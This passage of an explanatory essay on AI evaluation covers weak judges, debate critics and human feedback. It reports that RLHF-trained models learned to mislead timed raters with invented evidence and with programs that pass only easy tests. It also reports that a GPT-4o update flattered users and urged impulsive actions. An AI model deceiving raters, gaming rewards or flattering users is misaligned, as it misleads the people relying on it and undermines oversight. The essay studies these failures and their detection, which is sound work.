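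GPT-4o chose the right answer in 51% of pairs with a plain prompt and 57% with a more elaborate one. Five reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored 59% to 64%. The largest matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest language models at the time. The smallest scored 59%, even though it could not have written most of these answers. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers can train a weak model as a specialised judge of a stronger one.

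But the scoring rules favour the reward models. Each language model judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and was marked wrong if its verdict changed, so guessing would score 25%. Reward models score each answer separately, so order doesn't affect them and guessing would score 50%. The comparison therefore exaggerates their lead. Their overall results are still clearly better than chance, since the sampling error on 350 pairs is about plus or minus 5 points, but on coding four of the five scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

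Even 64% accuracy is low for practical purposes. A predictor with that accuracy and balanced errors, comparing two evenly matched models, would increase the value of trusted labels by only about 8%.

Language models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored 81% at its highest setting. Newer judges are therefore likely to score higher on these pairs, but a benchmark made from a newer model's mistakes would be harder again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64% of the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers correctly, but only 45% of a second set the team built from Claude's own answers.

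The benchmark also gives evidence on the theorem's assumption that judging is about as hard as solving. Across all 350 questions, three of four models were about as accurate at judging the pairs as at answering the questions, and the fourth was 7 percentage points more accurate at judging. The results differed by subject. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, but on coding it solved 74% and judged 60%. An older judge is therefore more likely to be useful on a new model's mathematics than on its code. The comparison is rough, because a guess is more likely to be right when choosing between two answers than when solving a problem.

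Adding more judges may not make up for weak ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested judges in Korean and English and found that leading ones struggled with questions that require complex reasoning and failed to penalise factual errors. On the Korean questions, combining the verdicts of several large models improved accuracy slightly, but GPT-4o alone was more accurate. The models' verdicts were too similar for them to correct each other.

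### Bounding the judge's error rates

The limit on label savings applies to methods that are right on average. A developer who accepts a small bias may get a more precise estimate, and a 2026 method does this by restricting how bad the judge can be. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate $\theta$ together with two properties of the judge: the share of failures it flags (TPR) and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags (FPR). The judge's overall flag rate is

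$$F = \theta\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\theta)\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{F - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

If the judge flags 17% of answers, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable answers, the failure rate is 10%. Estimates of the judge's two error rates are noisy when there are few human labels, so the method uses the labelled answers to calculate a 75% credible interval for each. It then searches for the failure rate and error rates that make all the data most probable, keeping the error rates within their intervals.

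In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unbiased methods. Fitting the judge's error rates separately according to how confident it was about each answer reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when labels were scarce. Because squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels.

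In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged one with 7 billion, so these savings don't show what a weak judge can do. The method also works with a weaker judge, but the judge's verdicts would be less informative.

The formula also shows why a developer shouldn't reuse error rates measured on an older model. Suppose the new model's true failure rate is 10%, but its failures are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. The judge flags 13% of answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 4.3%. If the judge still catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 15% of acceptable answers instead of 10%, because the new model's style is unfamiliar, the estimate is 16.4%. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the judge on the evaluated model's own answers. They also prove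 that if a developer fixes the error rates at wrong values, collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### Debate as an aid to weak judges

A developer can help a weak judge before it decides, instead of correcting it afterwards. In debate, one AI system defends an answer, another looks for faults in it, and the judge reads both sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. The gains were smaller when the judge could see everything, as it usually can when scoring a model's answer.

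Elasky and colleagues tested this second situation on competitive programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A stronger model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer to the judge without a critic. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong answers.

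| Debater → judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

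The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the Qwen gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

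In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because the two differences occurred together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show whether the critic's accuracy or the judge's checking matters more.

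Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a developer could get most of the gain from a single critique. In the successful pairings, the accuracy of the judge with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's alone, so a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict instead. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the critic might not be trustworthy. But these critics had no training or incentive to mislead, so the experiment doesn't test how well the judge would resist one that did.

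The stronger models were also better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. On tasks like these, help from a critic could make a judge right more often than the model it evaluates, and the judge could then save more than half the labels. But a program could check the answers to all of these problems. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also help with research proposals and long pieces of writing, where flaws are harder to confirm, but they have not tested this.

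## When human raters approve wrong answers

Trusted labels can correct a weak judge only if the people who supply them can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they can't, a preference predictor may match their ratings perfectly and still train a policy to give convincing wrong answers. New comparisons from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because the raters prefer those wrong answers.

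Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is then 55%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, approval rises to 67.5% while accuracy stays at 50%. A developer who used the old error rates to correct for the raters' mistakes would estimate accuracy at 92%.

### An experiment with timed raters

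*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF leads real people to approve wrong answers, using two tasks where correctness could be checked independently.

In the reading task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit. Raters saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average). Raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs.

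The 35 reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 programming raters were students with Python experience. The team paid them more for correct verdicts and had already dropped candidates who were careless or who simply agreed with the model. These raters were probably more careful than the anonymous volunteers who supply much preference data.

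The team used three rewards. For reading, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train on. In a pilot, raters had mostly tried two or three simple inputs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This reward predicted a rater's verdicts almost as well as another rater's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. Actual correctness correlated less closely with the verdicts, at 0.49.

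| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The paper's abstract gives the rise in wrong answers accepted as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures, from the first and third rows, are percentage points. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than guessing.

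The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Each setting had about 100 such questions. If each answer had one rating, sampling error is about 13 points either way, which makes the size of each rise uncertain but not its direction. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's answers. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

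Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But training had changed the answers. The original model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, while the trained model stayed consistent and invented better evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the dataset's tests, while the original model's program passed 58% of the dataset's tests but failed the rater's first one.

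In a smaller comparison on 160 of the questions, the team rewarded verified correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. For programming, the main difference between the two experiments was that a program had to pass all the tests in this one, but only two easy tests in the other.

### Problems in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined Wen, Zhong and colleagues' code and disputed the claim that the set-up was standard RLHF. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not assess whether an argument was true and could only reward arguments that sounded right.

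The policy had too little information as well. The code cut the stories to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can raise its reward mainly by guessing and then defending the guess persuasively. A table in the original paper's appendix shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include the story, but the paper doesn't mention that the policy's stories were cut so short.

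The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off the ends of 30% to 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check.

They then reran one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. Using the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and the published starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

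For the corrected version, they gave the policy and the reward model the whole story. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B because they needed a model that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts, partly so that the policy would reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the reward model without access to them. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so by Chandna and colleagues' definition the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts their claim that the missing information alone caused the original hacking, and means the new model or the new prompts must have mattered too. According to the longer version of the critique on LessWrong, an online forum, the new prompts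 described a system for marking which quotations appeared in the story. If it worked as described, it would have made invented evidence much easier to penalise.

The critics' definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall. A policy whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same would not count as reward hacking, although that outcome most concerned Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Detecting it would have required human raters, and the critics did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain models in the other two settings, partly because each run in the reading setting took eight large processors about three days.

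They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, and note that it has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how often, or how strongly, ordinary training on annotators' judgements has this effect. For programming, they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the result.

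The original team replied in the LessWrong version that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. It had left the passage out to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. The team also called the experiment a "model organism", meaning a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, and stood by its claim that the deception was unintended.

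The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since real raters often judge answers without checking the sources. It is less convincing about the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The term "model organism" also fits poorly with a paper that contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier work on deliberately induced deception.

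### What the two papers support together

The human results remain valid because the bugs affected how the policies were trained, not how people judged their answers. Raters who could read the passage or run the code accepted many more wrong answers after the policies were trained. A policy optimised against a reward model with too little information can therefore learn to mislead people who have more.

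The evidence doesn't establish that RLHF does this by default. In the only setting anyone has rerun, accuracy improved substantially once the models had the information they needed. The increases of 18 to 24 points are best read as results for policies trained with a badly limited reward, and the effect would probably be smaller in a well-run project.

The runs that rewarded verified correctness weaken the critique a little. If they used the same shortened inputs, which seems likely, the policies could still learn to be more accurate, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation and the choice of reward also mattered. This argument is strongest for programming, where most prompts were complete.

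*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination in other tasks. After RLHF, the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements).

None of these experiments compares weaker policies with stronger ones. Both policies in the timed experiment had about 7 billion parameters, and training made them more persuasive without making them better at the task. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but those it did make might be harder to find in three or ten minutes. The share of wrong answers that raters approve could therefore rise or fall.

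### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem affected ChatGPT in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data.

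Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.4 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.25, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem. All three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05.

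Before its release, the update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

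Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the positive test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The Decoder's later report, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, differs on what the testers said. It cites a New York Times account that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had done well in A/B tests because users came back more often. If this account is right, the people whose job was to look for the problem saw it, and the company gave more weight to the usage figures.

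OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

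### Bad predictions or bad feedback

OpenAI's account suggests that the user-feedback signal predicted user feedback fairly well. The company trained the model partly to give answers that earn a thumbs-up, and test users liked the result. But the feedback was a poor measure of quality, because people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when preference data bias a reward towards agreement and change a model's behaviour.

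Part of the failure came from OpenAI's decisions rather than from the predictor or the users. OpenAI chose how much weight to give each signal, which evaluations to run and whether to listen to its testers. A perfectly accurate predictor of thumbs-up ratings would not have prevented any of these mistakes, and might have made the flattery worse.

The reward models may also have overestimated how much people like flattery, and so taught the policy to flatter too much. OpenAI has not published accuracy figures for these models, so this can't be ruled out. Users approved of the model in a small test, but within two days of the full release, early usage and feedback helped convince OpenAI that something was wrong. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A predictor that is right about a user's first reaction to a reply can still be wrong about that user's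 opinion a month later.

The paid raters in the timed experiment had to find the right answer and earned more if they succeeded, whereas someone who presses thumbs-up in ChatGPT is only reporting that they liked a reply. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction, which suggests that user feedback is riskier to optimise than paid annotators' judgements. Developers can help annotators with better instructions and incentives, but they have little control over why a user presses a button.

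### Testing against checked answers

Developers can collect new ratings to find out whether a predictor still matches people's ratings. To find out whether the ratings still match quality, they need answers that someone has checked in another way. They can run programs, compare answers to mathematics problems with known solutions, and give experts enough time to examine proofs or medical advice.

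The most direct test is to measure the share of wrong answers that raters approve for each new policy. A developer needs only about 60 wrong answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 40% to 65%. The wrong answers should be mixed with correct ones so that raters don't become suspicious. Finding the wrong answers takes most of the effort, because someone has to check the policy's work first.

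Ratings are still useful for the rest of the evaluation, because a developer can use a sample of checked answers from the new policy to correct the average rating, as with a judge model's verdicts.

A predictor's agreement with human raters is a poor substitute for this kind of check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated grader that uses web search to look for factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims, but when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right about errors the humans had missed.

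Simple arithmetic shows why the agreement figure alone can't settle the matter. If the grader is right on 90% of claims, the reviewers are right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of claims. They would agree just as often if the reviewers were the more accurate of the two. Only a check of the disputed claims can tell these cases apart, and retraining the grader to match the reviewers could make it less accurate.

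Inspecting a model's internal states cannot yet replace checking its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that takes those states as input. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them on cue, but it did little better than chance on wrong programs from their own trained model.

Sycophancy is harder to test because there is often no correct answer to compare with. A developer has to set a standard for good behaviour and have people who understand it judge the responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, for conversations about mental health, the company worked with more than 170 specialists and reduced responses that fell short of its standard by 65% to 80%. The reduction measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's standard, so someone who disagreed with that standard would interpret the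 result differently.

OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In early tests with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether it used the same scoring method in training and testing. If it did, some of the measured improvement could reflect flattery that the method misses. Experts who didn't help design the score could check this by reading a sample of the answers it rates as acceptable.

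Checking answers against tests or an answer key can also miss errors. A program can pass all 34 tests and fail on an input that none of them covers. The answer key in the reading task shows only which option is right, so a policy can choose the right letter and support it with an invented quotation. To catch that, the developer would also have to check the argument.
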